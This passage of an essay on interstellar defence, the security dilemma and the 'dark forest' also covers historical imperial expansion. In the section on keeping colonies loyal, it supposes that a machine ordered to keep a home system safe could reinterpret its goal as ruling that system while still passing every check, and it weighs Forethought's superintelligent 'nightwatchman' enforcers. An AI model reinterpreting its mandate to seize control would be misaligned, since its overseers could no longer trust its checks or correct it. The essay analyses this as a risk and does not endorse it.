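The blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reconstructs the argument and finds that it shows only that settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war, not that war is likely. The post also argues that isolation should reduce conflict, because Hobbes's trap needs scarce resources and a neighbour who might take them. People have little reason to care what a settlement 200 light years away is doing.

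This is a good objection to Torres's picture of a settled galaxy, but it is weaker against defensive colonies. A contented civilization would put those within 10 or 20 light years of home, perhaps arm them, and expect them to watch others. The colonies would have strong reason to care about their neighbours.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney reaches a similar conclusion from dangers much nearer to Earth. *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford, 2022) summarises his book *Dark Skies* (2020), which divides plans for space into three kinds. Deudney warns against military uses. He favours what he calls planetary security, which includes monitoring treaties and the environment, protecting Earth from asteroids and doing much more space science. He opposes settling other worlds, mining asteroids and building large structures in space, even if people become able to do these things. Colonies could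 fight Earth or each other and steer asteroids into their enemies, and their descendants might eventually have so little in common with humanity that they wiped it out. He doubts that people will build institutions strong enough to prevent this. A contented civilization could accept almost all of his advice, since it can protect itself with telescopes and asteroid defences around its own star, without founding a colony.

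Crawford replies that humanity already lives without a common government and has to solve that problem on Earth anyway. He proposes a federation that would deal only with matters nations cannot handle on their own, and thinks it could later extend to settlements in space. This seems reasonable for the Solar System, where messages take hours at most. But a single exchange with a member 20 light years away would take 40 years.

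Crawford also cites an older argument by the scholar Hans Morgenthau that a community must exist before a state can govern it. The American colonists already felt they were one people when they wrote their constitution. Settlers around different stars would begin as one people and gradually stop being one, so their federation would probably weaken.

### Ćirković's reply

Ćirković answers Torres under five headings.

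Torres expects future beings to have changed almost beyond recognition, yet to fight for the same reasons as people. Ćirković first objects that aggression, territorial behaviour and loyalty to kin come from natural selection, which should stop shaping beings that design their own descendants. His example is a society of minds running on computers in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. They copy themselves easily, travel where they like and have nothing to compete for. He admits that differing goals could still cause conflict, but thinks Torres has to show that they would lead to war.

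This doesn't resolve the security dilemma, because fear of a neighbour's weapons doesn't depend on inherited aggression. Selection may also continue without genes. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that if digital minds can easily copy and modify themselves, uncontrolled competition could make them evolve rapidly.

Under the second heading, Ćirković accuses Torres of conflating different things, such as speculation that physics supports and speculation that it doesn't. A weapon that scattered the stars of the Milky Way would need about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, as much as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release, and would take tens of millions of years or more to work. The correction is fair, but a much smaller weapon could still ruin the planets of a civilization with one star.

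Ćirković also separates settlement within the Solar System from settlement of nearby stars, the galaxy and other galaxies. In his view, only delays of thousands of years or more could have the effects that Torres predicts. Whether he is right depends on the disagreement about ancient empires. He also argues that even if an intelligent being could have almost any goal, not all strange goals would survive. For example, a being that wanted only spaceships would defeat one that wanted only paperclips. If so, a civilization content with one system should worry, because the spaceship maker is the kind of neighbour it fears.

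Third, Ćirković expects defenders in an interstellar war to have an advantage of orders of magnitude in information, supplies and concentration of forces. They could also destroy everything in their system except the star before an invader took it. Even if settlers held 99% of the galaxy's stars, a billion or more would remain for anyone who wanted resources. A group that wanted to spread its beliefs could do it more easily by sending messages.

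These points make wars of plunder seem unlikely. They apply less to a frightened colony that attacks to be safe, and the balance between neighbouring stars is probably much closer than Ćirković suggests. He makes an exception for a huge gap in technology, which he thinks almost impossible between human groups. But such a gap could open if a contented civilization lost interest in research while its colony continued it for a few thousand years.

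If he is right about defence, the home system would have little to fear from a rebellious colony, but it could not force the colony to obey. It would also have little need of colonies, because it could defend itself without them. If attack is stronger, the home system could punish a rebellion, but a single rebellious colony might be able to destroy the home system.

Ćirković's fourth objection is moral. Minds and cultures will become more diverse on Earth too, so if diversity leads to war, Torres's reasoning would justify suppressing it everywhere. Hostile groups on one planet could also reach each other much more easily than groups in different star systems. He adds that the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. Torres could answer that the danger comes from diversity beyond the reach of any common government, and that a common government is at least possible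 on one planet. The objection still applies to a government that wants to stop every dissident from leaving.

His fifth heading covers aliens, whom Torres leaves out. If humanity stays at home, others may take the rest of the galaxy. And if settlement does lead to war, some alien faction would find people confined to Earth an easy target, so following Torres's advice would be self-defeating. Of these two outcomes, a civilization content with one star system would mind only the attack. However, its own colonies could become dangerous long before any aliens were likely to arrive.

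### Forbidding settlement to keep control

Robin Hanson thinks a civilization might stop expanding in order to stay in control. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he notes that human groups have enforced norms on larger and larger scales, from bands of foragers to worldwide rules. He expects a strong world government within a few centuries, which might limit population growth, economic competition and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo these limits by allowing what the government forbids, and they would also lower the status of its leaders.

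The government could try to rule the colonies, but it would wait years for every report, and distant colonists could not take part as equals without slowing every decision. One lasting loss of control would be enough to let a colony expand unchecked, even if the government kept control of all the others. Such a loss becomes more likely as colonies multiply and spread out and as technology improves, so the government may ban settlement beyond some manageable limit.

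Hanson accepts that a civilization with a ban on expansion would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that expands. But he thinks that meeting could be a billion years away, and he expects more immediate concerns to outweigh it. He suggests that if aliens are behind some UFO reports, they must have enforced such a ban for millions of years, but his argument doesn't depend on this very speculative example.

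One reader replied that thousands of people escape North Korea each year despite the strictest limits on emigration, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever. The comparison is a little unfair, because a launch to another star is harder to hide than a walk across a border. Unlike Hanson's government, a contented civilization could also tolerate people escaping if they never came back.

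A ban also has to last. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example from the past is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but the same land fed more of them, so they won the fights over it. Three things could prevent such a future:

- a world government that bans advantageous but unwanted practices
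- strong cooperation among independent powers
- a strong advantage for defence, so that each power can ignore its competitors

Assadi argues that competition will probably decide the future if all three are missing. The probability of an evolutionary future is therefore at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given that) × P(no strong defence, given both)

Suppose the three probabilities for a civilization around one star are 20%, 50% and 50%, giving a combined probability of at least 5%. If it settles a hundred systems and can no longer govern them, the first two might rise to 95% and 90%, raising the combined probability to at least 43%. These figures are invented, but settlement clearly weakens the first two safeguards, leaving defence as the main one.

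Assadi's example of the third safeguard is the Andaman Islands, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers could not yet cross the ocean. The islanders did not need colonies to protect them, but they could not prevent the invention of better ships. A contented civilization may be in a similar position.

Assadi cites Bryan Caplan's warning that a tyrannical world government might be unusually stable, because nobody could compare it with any other. Even a world government that lasted a million years before splitting up would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that Earth remains habitable, and its ban on settlement would probably end with it.

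### Ways to keep colonies loyal

A civilization could send machines to other stars to gather resources and ship them home, without founding a settlement. The home government would then decide how to use everything, and no local population could develop interests of its own. But shipping uses a lot of energy. A kilogram of hydrogen travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has about 70% as much kinetic energy as fusing it would release. A contented civilization doesn't want the resources anyway, so for it the method would only be an elaborate way to deny them to others. Machines that can mine a star system and repair themselves for centuries also need most of the abilities of a colony, and they could become one if their goals drifted.

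Machines may keep their goals better than people do. Assadi notes that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Advanced AI systems need not die. They could use error correction to preserve information, and their owners could reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. If a system stores three copies of its goals, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damage before the next check, the chance that two are damaged is about three in a trillion.

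Such checks protect the stored text of a goal but not its interpretation. A machine ordered to keep the home system safe might decide, after 10,000 years, that safety requires ruling the system, and it would still pass every check. Somebody also has to notice the change and be able to reset the machine, which is hard from ten light years away.

Forethought proposes going further and putting a "nightwatchman" on every probe that leaves the Solar System. This would be a superintelligent AI that enforces a short list of rules and otherwise leaves the settlers alone. It would stay stronger than anyone else in its colony, stop any probe from leaving without a copy of itself on board, and accept new rules from a legitimate authority. The proposal is a response to galactic anarchy, in which every star governs itself. Forethought considers it a "statistical inevitability" that, among a huge number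 of slowly diverging systems, some would do something terrible, such as creating vast suffering. The expected number of nightwatchman failures, over all colonies and all time, would therefore have to be far below one.

Forethought acknowledges that the nightwatchmen would need to watch a great deal of what people do, that a bad set of rules might last forever, and that one bug could affect every colony if the nightwatchmen were all identical. Using different designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. If there were 100 colonies and each design had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, a single shared design would carry a 1% chance of all 100 failing together. With 100 separate designs, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%, but it would be practically impossible for all of them to fail. Forethought worries about a single system that destroys everything, which favours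 a shared design. A contented civilization might prefer separate designs if it could survive one hostile neighbour but not a hundred.

A more traditional solution is a governor with a garrison. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that replacements and supplies would take generations to reach a colony 25 light years away, and asked why the soldiers should obey a distant authority. They would marry the settlers, or their machines would depend on the settlers' factories. A garrison also brings together the people best able to take over a colony, and in several empires on Earth, local commanders started new conquests.

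Colonies could police one another instead, perhaps by exchanging regular signals and investigating any silence. At the density of stars near the Sun, a system's nearest neighbour is on average about four light years away, so ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive more than 40 years after a revolt began. In Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury example, machines take a planet apart in 31 years. The police would therefore face a fully developed industry unless they already kept a force in the rebel system, which would be another garrison. Every colony would also need the means to attack its neighbours, so one disloyal colony would be more dangerous.

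Occupying the surrounding systems early might leave a rebel colony nowhere to go. Armstrong has a similar idea in *Hidden universal expansion*, although his "runaways" are other civilizations that flee from an expander. With a century's warning, they might build ships and escape at high speed, perhaps never to be caught. The expander should therefore surround them before building anything visible, such as solar collectors around stars. One reader asked why the expander would care, since the fugitives pose no threat. Armstrong replied that over billions of years they could develop weapons against it, especially if interstellar war favours the defender.

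Another reader suggested that fortifying a system might take only a few thousand tons of observatories and industry, because a head start would be enough to beat any probe that arrived later. That would make encirclement easy to begin, but there would be no natural place to stop. About 77 systems lie within 20 light years of the Sun, and blocking every exit out to 25 light years would mean occupying about 73 more. Any of those new colonies could also break away, with open space beyond it.

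### What a contented civilization can afford

An expander with a thousand systems loses only 0.1% of its territory when one breaks away, so it can survive many breakaway colonies. A contented civilization can't absorb breakaways this way, but it can take several precautions that would make an expander fall behind its competitors.

A civilization content with one star system can delay sending probes. Forethought suggests holding them back until people have thought carefully about the rules, and possibly until technology is close to its limits. A civilization racing to expand could lose stars to rivals with each year of delay, but a contented one would lose only a little protection. It could use the time to test its machines in its own system, where it could still switch them off.

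A civilization that needs only one star system can also do without self-replicating probes, which rapid expansion requires. A sentinel built at home and unable to copy itself might fail or send false reports, but it could not build a rival industry.

A civilization that needs only one star system can let its colonies go because, unlike one that expanded to gain resources, it never needed theirs. Settlers who could leave peacefully would have less reason to fight, and the home government would not have to send an army that would arrive half a century late. The main risk is that an independent colony would start to expand. Its founders could ask it to promise not to, but they would have no practical way to enforce the promise.

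## When defensive civilizations meet

A colony that kept its promise not to expand could still frighten its founders. It would build telescopes, lasers and launchers to protect itself, and from several light years away these would look much like preparations for an attack. The colony would see the founders' defences the same way.

The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that share no government fear attack from one another, so each gathers power to protect itself. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst too. Herz saw this as a vicious circle, because nobody ever feels entirely safe.

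*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how this dilemma can trap even states that only want to keep what they have. A person can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but a state's defences usually threaten other states. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same navy could raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Leaders who overlook this tend to treat a neighbour's alarm as proof that the neighbour has bad intentions. When the US Senate discussed the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any country that felt threatened by it must have a guilty conscience.

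Even though neither wants the other's star, two contented civilizations might arm more heavily against each other than two greedy civilizations that were busy with something else. Jervis points out that states that value security above everything else react to the smallest threats and want the most arms, while states with pressing needs at home hold back because arms would take resources from those needs. A contented civilization has already met its needs, so it lacks this reason to hold back.

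### A game between two contented civilizations

Jervis compares the problem to the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. They all prefer stag, but each will stay only if he trusts the others to stay.

Suppose two contented civilizations must each decide whether to hold back or expand into the systems between them. The table gives invented values for one civilization, and the other's are the same.

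| | The neighbour holds back | The neighbour expands |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Expand | 8 | 6 |

Expanding alone is worth only 8 because colonies bring risks and the civilization has no use for the territory. If both expand, each faces an armed neighbour. A civilization that holds back while the other expands could lose its home.

Let p be the chance that the neighbour holds back. Holding back is the better choice if

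10p + 0 × (1 − p) > 8p + 6(1 − p)

which means that p must be more than 75%. Two civilizations that were each 70% sure of the other would both expand and get 6, although both would have preferred to stay at home and get 10.

What matters most is how much a civilization loses if it holds back while its neighbour expands. If its defences are strong enough for it to keep 5 instead of 0, holding back is better whenever p, the probability that the neighbour also holds back, is above one third. If it could keep more than 6, holding back is better whatever the neighbour does.

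Jervis lists other changes that make cooperation more likely. In the same game, the threshold would fall to 50% if mutual restraint were worth 14 instead of 10, perhaps because the two civilizations exchanged discoveries. It would also fall to 50% if mutual expansion were worth only 2, because both would have more to fear from a race.

Baum (2010) argues in *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter* that the outcome of a meeting may depend on the civilizations' ethics as well as on their power to destroy each other. If each civilization in the game cared half as much about its neighbour's result as about its own, it would hold back at any p above 42%.

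Distrust can also spread from a few expanders. Suppose that 10% of civilizations always expand. The contented ones differ in how much they fear holding back while others expand, so the minimum p (the chance that another civilization holds back) that each requires is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. If all the contented civilizations held back, p would be 90%, which is too low for a fifth of them. Once that fifth expands, p drops to 72%, which is too low for more than half. It then drops to about 40%, which is below every minimum, so they all expand. If strong defences brought every minimum below 50%, the same expanders would not set off this collapse.

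Planners may not consider the best outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building, but left out the possibility that neither would.

### Jervis's four cases

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and on whether others can tell them apart.

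| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others can't tell defence from preparation for attack | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| Others can tell | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and peaceful states may get a warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous case because its leaders believed that attack was stronger, although trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. If the leaders had known this, they could have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. He thinks defence has had the advantage in most periods, but armies have been useful for both attack and defence.

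The spending ratio that determines how many systems a defender needs also determines whether an arms race ends. Suppose each civilization needs one armed outpost to offset every three that its neighbour builds. If the neighbour builds nine, the civilization adds three, the neighbour adds one, and the race stops after about 13 outposts in all. If each instead needs one and a half outposts to offset one, the responses grow from 9 to 13.5 to about 20, and the race never ends.

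The other part is whether striking first with existing forces gives an advantage, which matters in a crisis. A civilization that lives on a planet might need a thousand times less energy to deflect a projectile than its enemy needs to launch it, and still lose everything to a laser that gives no warning. The arguments over whether defence is stronger between neighbouring stars are closely balanced, so it is very important to distinguish the two parts.

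Sentinels that only watch can alarm a neighbour while they travel, although they should be the least alarming measure because Jervis counts warning systems as purely defensive. A 1,000-tonne sentinel moving at a tenth of the speed of light has as much kinetic energy as 108 gigatons of TNT releases, about 17 times the world's nuclear stockpile as estimated in *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013). Until it brakes, a neighbour can't distinguish it from a projectile. A civilization could avoid much of the alarm by never launching towards an inhabited system.

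Armed sentinels and buffer zones are harder to excuse, because a base that can intercept ships can also send them. The earlier calculation gave a best radius of 18 light years, so two zones of that size would overlap if the home stars were less than 36 light years apart. Jervis notes that attempts to create buffer zones alarm others with a stake in the area.

How threatening resource denial looks to a neighbour depends on the method. A token claim threatens nobody. Removing a system's planets leaves the system nearly useless as a base, even to the civilization that did it, but a neighbour would see the machines long before the result and might wonder whether its own planets were next. Sterilization would look worst, since a neighbour has a living planet of its own.

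Even defences that never leave home can threaten a neighbour. By the earlier figures, deflecting a million-tonne projectile away from an Earth-sized planet takes about 10²³ joules within three and a half minutes. If lasers with apertures one kilometre wide delivered that power, they could also light up a planet ten light years away about 37 times as brightly as the Sun lights Earth. For lasers that only had to protect a small moving habitat, the figure would be about 0.6 times. A civilization that dispersed into habitats would therefore be less threatening to its neighbours and harder to hit, as long as it did not build many of these lasers or link them into a wider array.

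### What distance changes

Each civilization sees the other as it used to be. Korhonen estimates that if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, and an attack would arrive at least 400 years after the events that prompted it. With 100,000 civilizations, the delay would be almost 900 years. Both estimates rest on very optimistic assumptions about how common civilizations are.

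Promises are hard to check at such distances and may not bind anyone for long. Jervis observes that leaders can't commit their successors. At 200 light years, an assurance might arrive a century after the people who gave it had died, and any reply would go to their descendants.

He also notes that a state which can survive being cheated doesn't have to act at the first sign of trouble, and can let the other side move first and then respond. Between stars, this is true only of slow attacks. If a neighbour ten light years away launched ships at a tenth of the speed of light, anyone who saw the launch would have 90 years' warning. A laser gives no warning, so both sides have to decide as though they were moving at the same time.

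Two civilizations are also unlikely to be equally advanced. If each arose at a random date within the same billion years, the chance that they arose within 10,000 years of each other would be about 1 in 50,000. The security dilemma requires two parties that can hurt each other, so this should make it rarer. Korhonen argues that a civilization with no reason to fear another would gain no safety by destroying it.

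Neither civilization can easily tell how advanced the other is. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who approaches a modern seaside resort, sees sailing boats and concludes that his war galleon has nothing to fear. An advanced civilization might even set up decoys that imitate a primitive one, to find out who attacks them. Technology may also have a ceiling. If every civilization reached it within 10,000 years, nearly all old civilizations would be equally advanced.

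A colony and its founders would start out as equals, with similar technology and exact knowledge of each other's location. Aliens would be much less likely to have the same capabilities as the founders.

### The dark forest

The bleakest view of such meetings comes from the novelist Liu Cixin, whose *The Dark Forest* (2008) compares the universe to a forest full of silent hunters. In 2015 Chao Yu presented the idea in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* as a solution to the Fermi paradox. The argument has five steps:

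1. Every civilization wants above all to survive.
2. Civilizations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe does not.
3. No civilization can be sure that another is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful.
4. Technology can advance in sudden leaps, so a weak civilization may soon overtake a strong one.
5. The safest policy is therefore to stay hidden and to destroy any other civilization as soon as it is found.

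In *Game Theory in Space*, Holle wants to base space law on the assumption that inhabited planets must hide from one another, though he concedes that the assumption is neither a fact nor a law.

Contented civilizations stop growing, which contradicts the second step, but the conclusion still applies to them. Korhonen thinks the most threatening civilization may be one that can't or won't settle other systems but can send craft to them. It doesn't want anyone else's territory, but it has only one home to lose and knows very little about anyone else, so the existence of a neighbour may be enough to frighten it. A civilization spread over many systems could be calmer.

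*A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) supports the third step with an argument about language. On a leading theory of meaning, people learn what words mean by seeing others use them in a shared setting. Two civilizations that only exchange signals share no setting, so they could trade messages for centuries without understanding each other. Fear may then push both into the "risk-dominant" strategy, which is roughly the better choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do. In the game above, a civilization that gave its neighbour a 50% chance of holding back would expect a payoff of 5 from holding back and 7 from expanding. If strong defence let it keep 5 when it held back and its neighbour expanded, the expected payoff from holding back would rise to 7.5, making that the risk-dominant choice.

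The lack of a common language leads to disaster only if being caught unprepared is ruinous. The argument is also weak for a colony and its founders, who at first share a language and a history. Physical evidence could help even civilizations with no shared language a little, since an observer can recognise a dismantled launcher without being told what it is.

The fourth step, rapid progress, is a reason to strike before a neighbour becomes dangerous, but also a reason not to, because the neighbour will keep progressing while the attack is on its way. Korhonen warns that after several centuries of travel, an attacking force might meet far more advanced defenders.

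It may already be too late for any planet with abundant life to hide. Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, and a careful hunter would look for signs like that. Korhonen adds that a hostile civilization a billion years old could have put sentinels in most systems, and would have been foolish to wait until humanity had technology before attacking. As with sterilizers, Earth's survival is only weak evidence that no such hunters exist, but a hunter would be rather careless to destroy only civilizations it had detected by radio.

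### Whether a first strike would be safe

The fifth step assumes that a civilization can destroy another without suffering for it. Korhonen tests this with a simple model in which four things must go right. The attacker must identify the essential targets, hit them hard enough, destroy the victim's ability to retaliate for good, and face no third civilization that is willing and able to strike it in response. The chance of a counterattack is then

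1 − (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)

An attacker that was 95% sure of each condition would face an 18.5% chance of a counterattack. At 90%, the chance is 34%. To reduce it to 1%, the attacker would need to be 99.75% sure of each condition.

These figures are probably too high for the confidence levels given. The model treats every failure as a counterattack, although survivors might be too weak or too frightened to hit back. It also treats the four conditions as independent, when good intelligence would help with all of them. If the conditions always failed together, an attacker that was 95% sure of each would face a 5% chance of counterattack.

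Even so, a contented civilization would need a very good reason to accept an 18.5% chance of a counterattack. If a counterattack would do as much harm as the attack it feared, the civilization should strike only if it thought its neighbour more than 18.5% likely to attack. The earlier examples put its entire outside risk at 50 in a million. Even if only one counterattack in a hundred destroyed its home, the strike would carry a risk of 1,850 in a million, 37 times as high.

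Advocates of preventive war reply that any risk becomes a certainty if you wait long enough. Korhonen writes that a study group told President Eisenhower in 1954 that the United States should consider provoking war with the Soviet Union before it had enough hydrogen bombs to be a real menace. He calls the reasoning mathematically sound, but it assumes the risk never shrinks much. A constant risk of 1% per century compounds to 63% over 10,000 years, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the total never reaches 2%.

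An attacker would have to worry about survivors long after the strike. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people whose numbers grew by 1% a year could repopulate Earth to seven billion in a little over 700 years. Reaching that number in 700 years would take 2% growth, and at 1% it would take about 1,400 years, but either period is short compared with how long the attacker hoped to be safe. The attacker could leave sentinels behind to hunt survivors, but that would turn a single strike into a permanent occupation.

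A civilization considering an attack would also worry about witnesses, as a sterilizer would. Korhonen thinks that advanced species are probably rare, so any witnesses are more likely than not to belong to the victim's or the attacker's species, for instance as colonies. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue instead that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that many others exist unseen, and that something may be stopping them from attacking one another. If both sides believed this, each would expect the other to hold back, and they would escape the trap. But a civilization could just as well conclude that the others are hiding from something.

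The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Colder Wars* that retaliation won't keep the peace in space. Striking first looked attractive early in the Cold War because nuclear attacks could come from everywhere at once, devastated whatever they hit, left no real defence and gave little warning. Gwern thinks all four apply even more to asteroids or small moons thrown at a planet. Objections include how easy spacecraft are to see and how much energy it takes to accelerate a moon, and Gwern discusses some of them himself.

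His best argument is that the victim of an attack may be unable to tell who is to blame. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb to the country that made it from its flight path or fallout, but if a planet is hit by an object from the outer reaches of its own system, there may be nothing to trace. An attacker could even steal an asteroid from a third system so that the victim retaliates against the wrong party.

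An attacker gains little by hiding its identity when the victim knows of only one neighbour. Having more civilizations around makes it harder to assign blame, but also makes it more likely that one of them saw the attacker prepare. A founder and its only colony could not attack each other anonymously, unless a faction at home was a plausible suspect.

### Ways out of the dilemma

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has studied how states can build trust through costly signals, gestures that a peaceful state would make but an aggressor would not. Charles Glaser has argued that a state can send such signals by, for instance, buying defensive weapons, accepting arms limits or building fewer weapons than it could.

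A contented civilization is well placed to show that it is contented, because it can give up something an expander badly wants and hardly miss it. It could take apart its interstellar launchers or leave attractive neighbouring systems empty. Suppose its neighbour thinks it 60% likely to be contented, and expects 90% of contented civilizations to make the gesture and 20% of expanders to fake it. After seeing the gesture, the neighbour should be 87% sure that the civilization is contented, which is above the 75% threshold. If 80% of expanders would fake it, the neighbour should be only 63% sure, and the gesture would fail.

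Because of light delay, the gesture works only if undoing it takes much longer than the news takes to arrive. If a launcher takes 30 years to rebuild, a neighbour ten light years away that sees it dismantled knows it can't be rebuilt for another 20 years. A civilization 200 light years away learns only that there was no launcher two centuries ago. Such signals should therefore work between adjacent stars and fail across most of the galaxy. They also reveal where the sender lives, but Korhonen considers this a small risk because a nervous listener would have to ask whether the message was bait.

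Borders can work at greater distances because they don't need ongoing communication. Jervis notes that rivers and mountains are natural places to stop, which helps states agree on them as borders. The equivalent in space might be the midpoint between two home stars, which both sides can calculate without exchanging messages. They would have to define the border by distance rather than by a list of systems, since the stars move.

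An empty region between them would be better still. British statesman Arthur Balfour valued Afghanistan as a buffer because it had few roads and no railways, and Russia later wanted assurances that Britain would not build threatening railways in the British part of Persia. Two civilizations that each need only one star system could leave every system between them unsettled and lose almost nothing. Each could check the region for large industry by telescope, though they would miss a small dormant probe.

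Formal arms limits would be harder to maintain between stars. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, which left each better able to defend itself than to attack. Jervis also recommends inspection, and breaking a large bargain into small steps so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Ten steps, each needing a reply, would take 200 years between stars ten light years apart and 4,000 years at 200 light years. Each side could let the other station an observer in its system, who would see more than a telescope could, but the observer's reports would arrive no sooner. At either distance, a limit on launchers or lasers would give little protection if a civilization could evade it within a few years.

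Forces that could survive an attack and strike back depend least on communication. Jervis argues that missile submarines let both superpowers feel safe at once because neither side's submarines threatened the other's, so neither had to match the other's numbers. Fragile settlements alone would not make both sides safe. According to Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016), the astrobiologist Charles Cockell hopes that settlements in the Solar System will keep the peace because a hole in a dome could kill thousands. But if the side that strikes first can destroy the other's weapons along with its domes, that fragility is a reason to strike first.

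Gwern suggests in *Colder Wars* that a fleet could wait silently in deep space, listen for a regular broadcast from home, and set off for revenge if it stopped. A broken transmitter could then start a war. However, Korhonen points out that flights of decades or centuries leave no reason to hurry a response, so the fleet could investigate first. The owner would also have to tell its neighbour that the fleet existed without revealing where it was, and the neighbour could not verify the claim.

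The threat of retaliation works better between two civilizations content with one star system than between one of them and an expander. Korhonen estimates that a civilization will refrain from attacking if it could lose between 1% and 10% of everything it has. The estimate draws on a study that assumed a threat to ten cities would deter the United States or Russia. A civilization with one star system could lose nearly everything to a few projectiles. An expander with a thousand systems would lose only 0.1% with each one destroyed, so deterring it would require threatening at least ten.

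A civilization can protect its own people without waiting for a reply from anyone. Dispersing them into moving habitats would reduce its losses if its neighbour turned out to be an expander, so it would need less trust in that neighbour to hold back from expanding. It could also help its neighbour do the same. Jervis recalls that around 1960 some American analysts thought both sides would gain if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a rival that isn't afraid of losing its weapons has less reason to use them early. A civilization could send plans for shelters and defences at the speed of light, and a receiver that understood them would be safer without having to trust the sender.

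## What the history of defensive empires shows

Rulers on Earth have often tried to protect their land by taking more, even when they said they didn't want it. Historians can compare the letters of ministers and governors with what happened next, but we have no such records for civilizations around other stars. In 1883 the historian John Robert Seeley wrote that the British seemed to have conquered and peopled half the world "in a fit of absence of mind". The political scientist Nicholas Anderson uses this remark to introduce *A Theory of Inadvertent Expansion*, a chapter of his book about conquests that governments never ordered.

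### The turbulent frontier

The historian John Galbraith explained how a reluctant empire could keep growing in *The “Turbulent Frontier” as a Factor in British Expansion* (1960). During the first three quarters of the nineteenth century, the businessmen who increasingly dominated British policy thought of the empire as an expensive relic. Few of them wanted to give up the colonies, but they expected each one to pay its own way. An act of Parliament had condemned schemes of conquest in India as early as 1784. Galbraith's explanation of why the empire grew anyway has four steps:

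1. A governor has to keep order in his colony, but raids or wars beyond the border disturb it.
2. Orders from London take months to arrive, so he decides for himself, and annexing the troublesome area looks like the quickest solution.
3. Ministers in London complain about the expense and usually keep the land.
4. The colony has a new border with new disorder on the other side, so the next governor faces the same decision.

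A border that draws a reluctant empire into further annexation is called a turbulent frontier. The Cape Colony in southern Africa had several. Britain had seized the Cape in 1806 to protect the sea route to India, so the colony was itself a defensive acquisition.

1. In 1819, after a war with the Xhosa people to the east, the governor, Lord Charles Somerset, cleared the land between two rivers to leave an empty buffer. Within about ten years, people from both sides were living there.
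2. The Xhosa attacked the colony in 1834. The next governor, Sir Benjamin D'Urban, drove them back and in 1835 annexed land beyond the old buffer, as far as the Kei River.
3. The colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, thought the colonists had provoked the war. In December 1835 he told D'Urban to give the land back.
4. Thousands of Dutch-speaking farmers, the Boers, left the colony, partly because they were angry about this decision. They settled north of the Orange River, where they became a second source of disorder.
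5. After yet another war, Governor Sir Harry Smith annexed the land up to the Kei River again in December 1847. In February 1848 he also annexed the land between the Orange and Vaal rivers.
6. This involved the British in a land dispute between the Boers and the Sotho kingdom of Moshoeshoe, who defeated a British-led force in 1851. Ministers gave up the land between the Orange and the Vaal in 1854.
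7. In 1868 Moshoeshoe was losing a war against the Boers and asked for British protection, and the governor annexed his kingdom. In 1879 another British official started a war against the Zulu kingdom without permission from London.

British ministers twice overruled their governors in southern Africa and withdrew, but British rule returned to the Kei River after 11 years and to the land between the Orange and Vaal rivers in 1900.

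The colony itself caused much of the disorder. The Xhosa were losing their land, and each annexation gave them another reason to fight. Some colonists wanted that land for their sheep. A governor who thought only about raids would have seen each new raid as a reason to move the border again, although moving the border had helped cause it.

### Gorchakov's circular

Russian ministers described their advance into Central Asia in almost the same way. In November 1864 the foreign minister, Prince Alexander Gorchakov, sent a circular to Russia's representatives abroad, telling them how to explain it. The Duke of Argyll went through it point by point in the House of Lords in 1885, and the UK Parliament has kept a record of his speech. Gorchakov's argument was roughly as follows:

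1. Any civilized state that borders on nomads with no fixed social organization has to gain some control over them.
2. If the nomads raid its territory, it has to subdue them.
3. Once they are peaceful, they suffer raids from tribes further out, and the state has to subdue those tribes too.
4. If the state punishes raiders and then withdraws, they think it is weak.
5. The border should therefore take in the nomads and stop where farming and trading peoples begin, because a state can deal peacefully with them.

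Gorchakov's argument about tribes further out could justify an advance of any length. Only his rule about farmers set a limit, and he wrote that Russia had reached it at Khoqand, a khanate in the fertile country to the south. Seven months later, Russian troops captured Tashkent, a trading city in a rich farming district.

Many people in Britain took this as proof that the Russians had lied. Argyll disagreed, pointing out that the circular was an explanation, not a promise. Gorchakov had written that Russia "must" stop, but Argyll took this to mean only that going further would require serious sacrifices. He added that Britain had annexed larger and richer territories in India over the same period. He still thought it would be foolish to trust India's safety to anything the Russians said.

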